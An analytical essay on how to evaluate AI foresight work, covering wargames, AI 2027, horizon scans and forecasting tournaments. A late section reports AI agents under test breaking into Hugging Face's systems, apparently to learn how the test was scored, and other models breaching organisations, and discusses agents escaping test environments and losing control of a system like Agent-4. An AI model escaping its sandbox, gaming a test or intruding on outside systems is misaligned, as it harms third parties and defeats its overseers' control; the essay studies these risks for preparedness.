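*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of the three published sets, ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. The recommendations depended partly on two questions: whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or transforms them, and whether to restrict AI models or target the people most likely to misuse them. Players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

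In all three scenarios, players asked for better information about who had launched an attack, whether a company's claim was true, or where a disease was spreading. RAND plans to look for needs that recur across scenarios, reasoning that capabilities with several uses are especially worth developing. This makes sense, but any group with two hours and a short briefing will want to know more. The recurring request may reflect a real weakness in the US government or the format that the scenarios share.

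### Intelligence Rising and its recurring patterns

Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI, has been run more often. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. The game's main purpose is to teach players about AI risk, but the facilitators also use it to explore possible futures.

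Two of the four teams represent governments, usually those of the US and China, and two represent technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each two-year turn, a team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort among advances on a chart that shows which ones lead to others. Teams commit to their moves without seeing anyone else's, and they can keep some of their own secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, taking into account each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power.

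Radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, is at the top of the chart. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll determines whether it is safe. If several teams deploy one, each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system leads to a bad ending. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them were safe would be 80% with one deployment, 64% with two and 51% with three. A race with several winners is therefore dangerous partly because the rules give each team its own roll. If one roll covered all teams, perhaps because they share the same safety research, extra deployments would add no danger.

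Gruetzemacher and colleagues helpfully list the relevant rule or ruling beside most of the patterns they found. The table gives five examples.

| Recurring pattern | Rule or ruling that contributes to it |
|---|---|
| Governments react late and global stability falls | Companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early |
| Teams deceive one another | Teams can act in secret |
| Parties break agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly | The facilitator privately asks each party whether it wants to defect |
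| China nationalises AI companies more easily than the US does | The US team has to pass extra checks, such as one for opposition in Congress |
| US elections disrupt long-term plans | There is an election every two turns, and a dice roll helps decide it |

The designers chose the rules because they believe the world works roughly as the rules describe, and a player whose treaty collapses may understand for the first time why inspections matter. But if a rule makes an outcome likely, seeing that outcome in 43 games is no more evidence about the world than seeing it in one.

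Other patterns come from the players. Players representing China and the Chinese company often sat together and planned as one team without being told to. Players also tended to portray China as careful about AI safety and more predictable than the US. Most of the in-person games took place in Britain, and all but one of the others were elsewhere in Europe or in the US, so these patterns are mainly evidence of how Western players imagine China.

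This matters because the facilitators learned from what they saw. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they became more accepting of China "winning" an AI race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They may be right, but they based this view partly on watching people who may know little about the Chinese government play its leaders. They also saw that even American players struggled to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one. If players have trouble portraying the other party in their own country, an exercise may leave them more confident about foreign leaders without making them better informed.

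The most striking pattern, and a harder one to explain away, is that no team ever delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. Many of these players knew about AI risk and had argued for safety earlier in the game. Some groups agreed to pause development before that stage, often with better results. This suggests that competitive pressure can override people's stated concerns. But players also want to win and to see how the story ends, and nobody dies if they are reckless. A real chief executive would also have to answer to staff and regulators, and could be prosecuted.

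The facilitators acknowledge that their own role is a further limitation, because all three helped to design the game, ran it and co-wrote the paper. They had records on a standard form for only 17 of the 43 games and relied on memory and some client reports for the rest. They exchanged lessons along the way, so their impressions are not independent. They recruited groups by word of mouth, mostly among people interested in AI, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common.

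The game also concentrated on large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft and left out start-ups, which went on to build many of the best AI products. The designers set a faster pace of AI progress than their own median forecasts, to convince players that progress could be fast, and by 2024 that pace looked surprisingly accurate. This was partly luck, but it shows that an exercise designed for teaching can contain assumptions that others can later check.

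### Exploring a problem and testing a plan

The researcher Elizabeth Bartels offers a useful way to decide what a game can show. As Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise her 2020 review, she distinguishes four types of policy game:

- **System exploration:** experts reveal how they think a problem works and how it might develop.
- **Alternative conditions:** organisers vary the circumstances and compare the decisions that players make.
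- **Innovation:** players look for options that depart from current policy.
- **Evaluation:** organisers judge players' actions against a standard.

Robot Insurgency is mainly a system exploration game, with some innovation when players ask for capabilities that don't exist. Such games are good at producing ideas but do little to show which ideas would work. For example, players said they needed to identify the attacker quickly, but none of the four groups tried the crisis with that ability. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion, which is fine for exploration but makes comparisons between runs less reliable.

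Smith and colleagues say that future runs may give players a way to analyse and attribute the attack, or a scenario in which the government has already strengthened critical infrastructure. Such alternative conditions games could show that a popular capability makes little difference, perhaps because players who know the culprit still can't agree on what to do.

Four runs would be too few for this. Suppose RAND randomly chose two of four groups to learn at the start that AI agents were responsible, and only those two decided to cooperate with China. If the information had no effect and two groups were going to cooperate anyway, chance would produce this result one time in six. With ten groups, five of them informed, chance would produce the equivalent result only one time in 252. RAND ran Viral Uplift ten times, so an experiment of that size is feasible.

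RAND may also ask players to criticise response plans it has written in advance. That would be closer to a test than asking what plans they would like, but players can criticise a plan without learning whether anyone could carry it out. To test a shutdown plan, for example, organisers could require players to find the dangerous machines and contact the companies that run them before the session ends, without cutting power to hospitals. If the players failed, that would show where the plan needs work.

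Almost any session produces discussion and a list of wishes, so an organiser who counts these as success will judge almost every session a success. It is better evidence of learning if someone later confirms a gap that the exercise found, or if the organisers change a plan because players could not make it work. Even these results don't show whether participants then make better decisions in their real jobs.

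### Testing a policy with a story

People who never attend a session can also learn from a scenario by arguing about it in public. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, suggests testing a policy by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether anyone in the story could serve their own interests better by acting differently. A proposal to "beat China" to AGI, for example, has to include what the US would do with its lead.

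One of the group's examples is strict liability, which would make AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause even if they had taken care. Suppose Congress passes such a law in 2026 and events otherwise unfold as in AI 2027. At first the law may discourage OpenBrain from releasing some risky products. But in 2027 the company is using a system called Agent-4 internally. Agent-4 makes the company's research 50 times faster, but OpenBrain doesn't know whether the system shares its goals. A Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

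If OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, it may lose control of it. If it shuts Agent-4 down, it gives up most of its research speed and DeepCent takes the lead. The law does little to change this choice. Liability works because companies expect to pay for the damage they cause, but if Agent-4 takes over, there may be no court left to make OpenBrain pay.

Liability is more useful in a story where criminals use an AI model to attack hospitals. The courts still work and the victims can sue, so the developer has a reason to take precautions. The AI Futures Project accepts that liability could help in such a future, or as part of a larger set of policies. Its example therefore shows that liability is a poor answer to a race between companies that may lose control of their systems, and someone who thinks that race is unlikely has no reason to abandon the policy.

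For more modest policies, the group suggests finding a story in which the policy matters and then asking how likely that story is. This is good advice, but it brings back the question of probability that judging exercises by learning was supposed to avoid. The group also doesn't treat a successful story as proof. It compares the story to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which helps weed out bad plans but isn't enough to win the contract.

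The group's best evidence for the method comes from its own work. While writing a new scenario, it wanted the US and China to agree to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. It then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for verifying compliance, and that much of this technology did not exist. So it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop the technology, and it reports that its real policy priorities changed as well. The only evidence for that change is the group's own report, but outsiders can check whether the technology exists.

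A commenter objected to asking what each actor's interests are, because leaders sometimes act on ego or whim, as in the example they gave of Donald Trump's tariffs. The group answered in a footnote that writers should state why an actor fails to pursue its interests. This makes the assumption visible, but it doesn't help anyone predict what an impulsive leader will do.

### A critic examines AI 2027's timelines model

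Public argument can also expose weaknesses in the forecasts behind a scenario. In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model behind AI 2027's estimate of when superhuman coders would arrive. One of his main targets was a version of the model in which each doubling of AI's time horizon takes less time than the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time. The time needed for *n* doublings is then

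5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

As *n* grows, this approaches 50 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite after a little more than four years, whatever its length at the start. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, take about 33 months, and twenty, roughly a millionfold increase, take about 44. An AI system that started with a time horizon a thousand times shorter would therefore reach the same level less than a year later. titotal objected that a forecast should depend more on what AI can do today, and that the authors had not justified such a curve well enough. He also pointed out that a graph they had shared publicly didn't match their model.

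Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledged several mistakes and unclear explanations and said they would fix most of them. They did not accept that the flaws undermined their main conclusion, and they still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. The AI Futures Project later published a new model, but at least some of the later changes to its dates had causes other than the critique. Three months after publishing that model, it reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. (It defines this milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.) Its reasons included a new version of METR's time-horizon measurements and results from newly tested models. titotal's critique showed readers how much the early dates depended on the shape of one curve,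 though it did not settle when such a system will arrive. He could show this dependence only because the original model was public.

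## The case for judging foresight by early warning

Foresight can also be useful by giving people time to act. Australia's government uses a system that searches news, research and social media for early signs of animal and plant disease. It once found a report of a herpes virus at a British oyster farm that had bought used equipment from a diseased farm in France. Analysts then found that farms the disease had shut down were selling their equipment abroad, and Australia began decontaminating all used aquaculture equipment on arrival.

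Most of the reports that an early-warning system collects turn out to be false alarms. People who value foresight for early warning accept this. They ask whether someone notices the real dangers early enough, and whether the damage avoided in those few cases justifies the effort of investigating all the other reports.

By this standard, a scenario with a 5% chance of coming true can be good. It has to warn people before the danger arrives, and about something they can still change, so prompting a lively discussion isn't enough.

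### Acting before the facts are clear

In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975), the management theorist Igor Ansoff pointed out that most of the firms surprised by the 1970s oil crisis had modern planning systems. Planners wanted information precise enough to put into a plan, and when they got it, they had little time left to respond.

Ansoff's alternative was to match the response to how much managers know. At first they may sense only that some threat is coming. Later they learn where it will come from, then what form it will take, and eventually which responses would work and what they would achieve. Managers with only a vague sense of threat can't plan against it in detail, but they can watch more closely and find out where their firm is vulnerable. Once they know the source, they can keep their options open, for example by finding a second supplier. They save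 expensive and irreversible measures for when they know what they are facing. An annual planning cycle is too slow for this, so Ansoff (1980) proposed in *Strategic issue management* that firms respond to signals as they arrive.

A company that tests AI agents could also match its response to the strength of the warning. If it has only a vague worry that agents might get out of a test, it can list the tests that have internet access, which takes little effort. If its researchers then see agents probing the limits of a test environment, it can authorize someone to disconnect the agents and rehearse the procedure. If an agent reaches an outside computer, the company can stop all such tests, a step too disruptive to take over every odd result.

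### From a signal to a decision

A complete warning system has five steps:

1. Collect signals, such as incident reports, research papers and unexplained test results.
2. Filter out those that are old news, implausible or too minor to matter.
3. Link each remaining signal to a scenario that explains what it could be the start of.
4. Name indicators that should appear if that scenario is getting closer.
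5. Set a threshold at which a particular person takes a particular action.

Filtering is probably the hardest step. A group of conservation scientists led by William Sutherland at Cambridge has published an annual horizon scan since 2009, and it discards most of the issues it collects. For *A Horizon Scan of Emerging Global Biological Conservation Issues for 2020*, the group scored 89 issues, debated 38 at a workshop and published 15. Participants submit and score issues anonymously. Before the workshop, the organisers usually ask people from other specialties to investigate each shortlisted issue, because outsiders have fewer preconceptions and the specialists will speak up anyway.

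The organisers also rank issues by their median score to reduce bias, as Sutherland and Ockendon (2019) explain in *Conservation issues on the horizon*. Suppose nine of ten participants give an issue 20 points out of 100 and one gives it 95. The mean is 27.5, but the median is 20. Using the median prevents one enthusiast from getting a favourite topic onto the list, but it also prevents the only participant who understands a new technology from getting it onto the list. Sutherland and Ockendon say they have struggled to find people with a good grasp of new technologies.

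Shankar, Bettenmann and Giones (2023) write in *Building Hyper-Awareness* that many organisations scan for weak signals but most then dismiss them as anomalies. A strict filter saves time on false alarms, but it may also remove the unfamiliar signals that the scan was meant to find.

### How to score a list of warnings

Suppose a group lists 50 possible dangers, and ten years later five of them have turned out to matter. The list's precision, the share of its warnings that proved right, is 5 out of 50, or 10%. If the list missed two other important developments, its recall, the share of important developments it included, is 5 out of 7, or 71%.

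Whether a precision of 10% is good depends on how hard the dangers were to find. If the group chose its 50 items from 1,000 candidates, of which only seven mattered, a random choice of 50 would have caught 0.35 of them on average. The group caught five, about 14 times as many. A grader needs to look at recall and precision together, because anyone can reach 100% recall by listing everything that anyone worries about.

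A grader can work out precision by following up the 50 items. Recall also requires a list of what turned out to matter, which people who have not seen the scan should write. People who have seen it will tend to remember the developments it listed and overlook the rest. The conservation scans began with a miss. Sutherland and Ockendon recall that when President Bush announced a biofuels programme in 2006, conservationists had not discussed its possible environmental effects. Checking old lists would not have revealed this miss, because biofuels weren't on any of them.

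The grader should also record lead time, the time from the warning to the last moment when action would still help. An 18-month warning is too late if the response takes two years to prepare. If two of the group's five correct warnings came too late, the group gave useful warning of only three of the seven developments, or 43%. Ansoff's modest early steps can improve this figure without better forecasting, because an organisation that has already found its weak points needs less time to respond.

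Whether the list was worth having depends on the previous section's rule that preparation pays when the expected damage averted exceeds the cost. Suppose a full response to one warning costs $5 million and averts $20 million of damage if the danger is real. Responding pays only if more than a quarter of the warnings are right, and only five of the 50 are, so the group shouldn't respond fully to all of them. But suppose it can watch each danger for $100,000, and that this narrows the list to ten while keeping four of the five real ones.

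| Policy | Cost | Damage averted | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond fully to all 50 | $250 million | $100 million | −$150 million |
| Watch all 50, then respond fully to 10 | $55 million | $80 million | $25 million |
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

This arithmetic shows why a graduated response can work. A list with 90% false alarms can be worthwhile if people can sort it cheaply before they spend much. But the example assumes that every danger does equal damage. If the real danger they drop while sorting is a catastrophe that would cost billions, they would have done better to respond to everything. People who scan for catastrophic risks should therefore weight each hit and miss by the damage at stake.

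### What became of 15 warnings from 2009

Few organisers check their old warnings. In *Ten Years On*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) checked the 15 topics from their first global scan. They reviewed what had happened to each topic, counted how often scientific papers and news stories mentioned it before and after the scan, and scored how much its importance had changed.

| Development by 2019 | Topics |
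|---|---|
| Widespread effects | 5 |
| Moderate effects | 6 |
| Low effects | 1 |
| Had not emerged | 3 |

The five successes include microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones to collect environmental data. Precision is 33% if only these five count, and 73% if issues with a moderate effect count too. Sutherland and Ockendon write that almost all the issues have become more important, which is generous given that the higher figure is 11 out of 15. At least two of the nine reviewers, Sutherland and Mick Clout, had also worked on the original scan. Using counts of papers and news stories left the reviewers somewhat less room for judgement, but they still had to decide what counts as a moderate effect.

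The review can't measure recall, because it covers only the topics on the list. Sutherland and colleagues also found little evidence of a link between participants' expertise and the topics they identified over ten years, which addresses the worry that participants in expert scans will simply nominate their own subjects.

A survey made soon after the scan helps to show which of its warnings were early. Sutherland, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review*, asked representatives of 12 conservation organisations about the 15 topics. Only 23% had heard of microplastic pollution. But 92% already knew about assisted colonisation (moving species to places where they could survive a changing climate), so the scan deserves less credit for that warning.

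The representatives also rated how urgently their organisations should respond, on a six-level scale that resembles Ansoff's graduated response. The scale runs from ignoring an issue to tracking it to acting immediately. They put 59% of their ratings in the three lowest levels, which require no more than tracking, and 7% in the highest. After seeing one another's ratings, they could revise their own. Expectations of action rose substantially for eight of the 15 topics, perhaps because people learned from their colleagues or didn't want to seem complacent.

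The ratings also show that noticing a danger and ranking it are different skills. The scan had presented both microplastics and changes in denitrifying bacteria to these organisations, and more of them chose the wrong topic. A third intended to work on the bacteria, which Sutherland and Ockendon later named as a topic that had not grown in importance. A quarter intended to work on microplastics, the same share as were already doing so.

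The mistake was at least inexpensive. Sutherland and Ockendon put the scan's budget at £9,000 a year, although this presumably excludes most of the value of the participants' time. At that price, one useful warning in a decade could justify the whole series.

### The scenarios of 2025 and the Hugging Face breach

No comparable ten-year review exists for AI scenarios, but the events of 2026 allow a first comparison. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. METR investigated and reported that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

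AI 2027 and RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, in which players advise the president during a cyberattack, both have similar premises to this. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team concludes that the company's expert hacking model might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. The Robot Insurgency scenario is closer to what happened.

| | Robot Insurgency | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
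| Attacker | AI agents that nobody controls | AI agents during a company's own test |
| Target | Robots, vehicles, power and water networks | A company that hosts AI models |
| Harm | Deaths in Los Angeles, attacks worldwide | Intrusion into computer systems |
| People who had to respond | The president's senior advisers | Mainly the two companies |

The organisers deserve credit for taking seriously a cyberattack that AI agents carry out without human orders. Smith and colleagues' main finding was the need to identify the attacker quickly, and the real case showed the same need. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The RAND report came out in October 2025, so anyone who read it then had almost nine months to prepare.

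But none of the report's three priorities covers the weak point, which was how well AI companies isolate the agents they test. A reader who followed all three would have been better prepared for the aftermath of the breach but no more likely to prevent it.

*A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* describes a similar case. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, the scientists' 2020 scan had listed the risk of diseases passing from animals to people. But they had not considered how a pandemic would affect conservation, which was the subject of their scan, so only a lenient grader would count this as a hit.

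Hindsight makes the match between the RAND scenario and the breach look better than it is. RAND had used nine scenarios by October 2025, and it is easy to pick out the one that resembles later events. If each of nine unrelated scenarios had a 15% chance of resembling some real event within a year, the chance of at least one match would be 77%. Many different incidents could also fit the description "a cyberattack by rogue AI agents." RAND didn't present the scenario as a forecast, and its report gives no probability to score.

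A well-chosen indicator might have been more useful than either scenario. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April. If AI companies had agreed in 2025 to look for any agent that reached an outside computer during a test, and to tell one another immediately, Anthropic's first case could have given OpenAI up to three months to check its own tests. This suggestion also benefits from hindsight. But the companies could have chosen this indicator without foreseeing the attack on Hugging Face, by asking what would happen first if agents began to escape from tests.

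### Warnings written by language models

People can now use language models to produce long lists of possible dangers with little effort. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, tested whether such lists are any good. They chose four products: a companion chatbot, an AI toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and a hypothetical app that matches people who want to die with assisted-dying services.

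The method was the Futures Wheel, a brainstorming exercise in which participants ask what would happen if a product came into use, then what would follow from each answer. Six agents running on the same language model worked through three rounds. Each was given a different attitude to AI, from alarmed to enthusiastic, because without these attitudes over 90% of the final consequences were negative. The agents then sorted their results into risks and benefits, and another model removed duplicates. This process was run 30 times for each product. Separately, 42 experts and 42 laypeople used the same method, some with help from AI.

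The researchers then had 170 experts rate the agents' risks and another 120 rate the human ones, without telling them the source. The experts judged 93% of the agents' risks to be systemic, meaning they could affect society or markets on a large scale. For people working without AI, the share was between 12% and 43% in every case but one. The experts rated the risks people came up with as less novel, but more likely and more severe.

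The 93% figure is less impressive than it looks because Fröhling and colleagues had told the agents to arrive at systemic consequences and had given the agents and the raters similar definitions of the term. Seven specialists they interviewed were stricter and judged about 75% of the agents' risks to be systemic. They rejected some risks because they would apply to any AI product, and others because the product was unlikely to cause them. For example, one specialist doubted that griefbots could cause social cohesion to collapse.

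These specialists also added 19 risks that the agents had missed. For example, a child might tell the toy that someone is hurting them, and no adult would find out. A manufacturer can act on a warning like this. By contrast, one of the agents' risks for the companion chatbot is that mental health emergencies rise globally and burden healthcare systems. It is hard to say what a manufacturer should do about this, or how anyone would trace such a rise to chatbots.

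All these ratings are opinions about risks and don't show whether any risk came true, so we can't calculate the precision or recall of either list from this study. The number of distinct results levelled off after about 20 runs, which suggests that running the same agents more often won't find everything. The agents also produced almost nothing about the environment, while the specialists quickly thought of electronic waste from discarded toys. Fröhling and colleagues recommend using agents for breadth and people for judgement. That seems sensible as long as the people also add risks of their own, because they can't find a missing risk by filtering the agents' list.

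### Thresholds and retirement dates

Critics can object that a long list of warnings cannot fail, because its authors can claim foresight if something on it happens and caution if nothing does. Some organisers come close to saying this themselves. The British Ecological Society's *Horizon Scanning Reveals Issues of Conservation Concern for 2010* describes the first conservation list as neither exhaustive nor ranked, and intended to stimulate debate. Nobody can fault such a list for leaving issues out or for putting a trivial issue next to a serious one.

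Authors can answer the objection by attaching a threshold and a retirement date to every warning. The threshold states what would have to happen for someone to act. The retirement date is when the authors will remove the warning and count it as a false alarm if nothing has reached the threshold. A warning about agents under test might look like this:

| Part of the warning | Example |
|---|---|
| Danger | AI agents under test break into outside organisations |
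| Indicator | An agent reaches a computer outside its test without permission |
| Threshold | One confirmed case at any company |
| Action | Every company suspends tests with internet access until outsiders have checked them |
| Retirement date | 31 December 2027 |

The conservation organisations in the 2012 survey named triggers that would make them treat an issue as more urgent. The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds, for example, would reconsider its position on cooling the climate with particles in the stratosphere if a government or company started releasing them, a trigger anyone can check. A British government agency chose a much vaguer trigger for artificial life, a "noticeable contribution to ecosystem functions at any scale", which two ecologists could easily interpret differently. The survey asked only for triggers that would raise an issue's priority, so it gave the organisations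 no rule for dropping one.

Retirement dates are harder to accept when the danger is a catastrophe. If nobody has lost control of an advanced AI system by the end of 2027, the danger may lie further ahead, and removing the warning could leave people unprepared. Authors can renew the warning, but they should first record that it expired and explain what they now expect to happen differently. A group that has renewed the same warning five times may still be right about the danger, but its readers would know that its timing has been poor and could stick to cheap preparations until an indicator appears.

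## Whether near-term accuracy says anything about a one-time event

A forecaster can be right about benchmark scores, data centres and company revenue for years and still be wrong about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. People who score scenarios think a good record on the smaller questions should earn some trust on the big one, while their critics think such a record shows skill at a different task.

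Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens won't reveal much about which of two forecasters is better. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe by 2035 a 10% chance and another gives it 1%, they will score 0.01 and 0.0001 if it doesn't happen, and 0.81 and about 0.98 if it does.

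| Outcome | Score of the 10% forecast | Score of the 1% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Catastrophe | 0.81 | 0.98 |

If 2035 passes without a catastrophe, a forecaster who put the probability at 1% will have a Brier score about 0.01 better than one who put it at 10%. This would happen nine times out of ten even if 10% were exactly the right probability. Over many such cases, the 10% forecaster would average 0.090 and the 1% forecaster 0.098 (lower is better), but a one-time event provides only one case.

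Sarma and colleagues call this the calibration problem and add two further difficulties. The first is that someone who is well calibrated on short, precise questions, such as whether a model will pass a certain score next year, may be badly calibrated on distant and vague ones. The second is that AI researchers lack forecasting expertise and superforecasters don't know the subject, and Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group. They cite Armstrong and Sotala, who studied 95 past predictions about when AI would arrive and could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from older predictions that had already failed. Most such predictions were informal and vague about what they were predicting, so their poor record reveals little about what careful forecasters can do.

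### What a hit is worth

Defenders of scoring can reply with Bayes' rule, which shows how much evidence should change a belief. A correct prediction favours one view over another only if it was more probable under the first.

Suppose an official is choosing between two views. On the takeoff view, AI will soon automate AI research and become very hard to control. On the gradual view, it will spread through the economy like earlier technologies. The official gives the takeoff view a 20% chance. Its supporters gave some milestone a 70% chance of happening this year, while supporters of the gradual view gave it 50%. If the milestone happens, the official's new probability for the takeoff view is

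(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.14 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 26%

Each further independent hit of this kind multiplies the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.5, or 1.4. The table shows what other results would do.

| Result | Probability of the takeoff view |
|---|---|
| Nothing known yet | 20% |
| One hit | 26% |
| Three independent hits | 41% |
| Three hits that always occur together | 26% |
| One miss | 13% |
| Any number of hits to which both views gave the same probability | 20% |

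The official would need to see 11 independent correct predictions in a row to go above 90%. But related predictions tend to succeed or fail together, so three correct ones are usually stronger evidence than one but weaker than three independent ones.

Good grades for AI 2027's near-term predictions don't necessarily support its view that a takeoff is coming. AI 2027 correctly predicted that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants, but someone who expected no takeoff at all could easily have predicted the same thing. A grader who wants to test the takeoff view should give more weight to claims that its opponents would have rejected.

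Even a hit on such a claim leaves part of the forecast untested. Suppose the official thinks a catastrophe has a 50% chance if the takeoff view is right and a 1% chance if the gradual view is right. The official's overall estimate is then about 11%. Three independent hits raise it to about 21%, but they don't test the 50% figure. Someone could accept every hit and still think companies would keep control of their systems during a takeoff.

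### What happened in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 partly to find out whether short-term accuracy could help people choose between long-term forecasts. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on particular dangers, and the 172 questions covered periods from the next few years to the end of the century. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

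By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
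| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts did so less. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view by about 65 to one. But all four depend on how fast language models improved, so it may be fairer to count them as one piece of evidence. The experts gave the four results an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%, so that one piece of evidence would favour the experts' view by only about two and a half to one.

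The experts' advantage may also have come from a general optimism about technology. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both AI and climate experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but this brought them closer to the truth only in AI. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

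The Institute then checked whether the more accurate participants had different views about long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Picking out the most accurate participants would therefore not have helped an official decide which estimate of AI risk to believe.

This result doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless over long periods, because the questions may have been unable to reveal a connection. Many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that assumed no change. A participant could therefore score well without understanding much about AI. Avital Morris, writing with the Institute, points out that experts and superforecasters often agreed about the short term but disagreed strongly about the dangers that the questions were supposed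 to predict. Questions they agreed on belong in the last row of the table of hits, where no result can help show which group is right about those dangers.

One question that resolves in 2030 could be more useful. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the result would favour the experts' view by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it would favour the superforecasters' view by only 99 to 91, which is very weak evidence.

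### Experts who follow AI every month

The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a round from late 2025 that included a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

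The Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader replied that the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, while four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. The experts did underestimate progress, but the miss amounts to a few problems.

A later round gives better evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked what AI's time horizon on METR's benchmark, at an 80% success rate, would be by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the rise the median expert expected by the end of the year had come within three weeks of the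 survey opening.

Other forecasters have done better. In the survey of 2025 predictions that Epoch AI analysed, half of the 421 respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual figure was 40.7%. They were also close on a test of machine-learning research, but they underestimated AI's progress at hacking. Kokotajlo ranked 41st of 413, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

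But respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. Epoch AI gives a good reason why the two groups could make similar predictions and still disagree about the longer term. Ege Erdil of the company Mechanize, for example, has argued that AGI is decades away, whereas Lifland expects it much sooner. An important part of their disagreement is how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards AGI. Someone who shares Erdil's view can expect high scores next year and see no reason to change their mind when the scores arrive.

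### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Most forecasting tournaments last a few years at most, but decades ago a few researchers asked people to forecast events in the 2020s. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scores forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. Participants estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated how likely national borders were to change.

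Experts on nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034 (lower is better), compared with 0.057 for the other participants. They also beat a rule that always predicted the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so they had not simply raised the alarm about everything.

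Experts on borders had no such advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092 for the others. Errors also grew about two and a half times as fast as they did for proliferation as the forecasts looked further ahead. So expertise helps with some long-range questions but not others, even when the same researchers ask them in the same way.

The sample was small, with only 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, adds that the questions may have been easy. For a pair of countries where only one went nuclear, the proliferation experts' 25-year forecasts would have given that country the higher probability 97% of the time, and even the other participants' forecasts would have done so 89% of the time.

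Experts on nuclear proliferation, unlike experts on AI catastrophe, also had past cases to learn from. By 1988 several countries had built nuclear weapons and others had abandoned their programmes.

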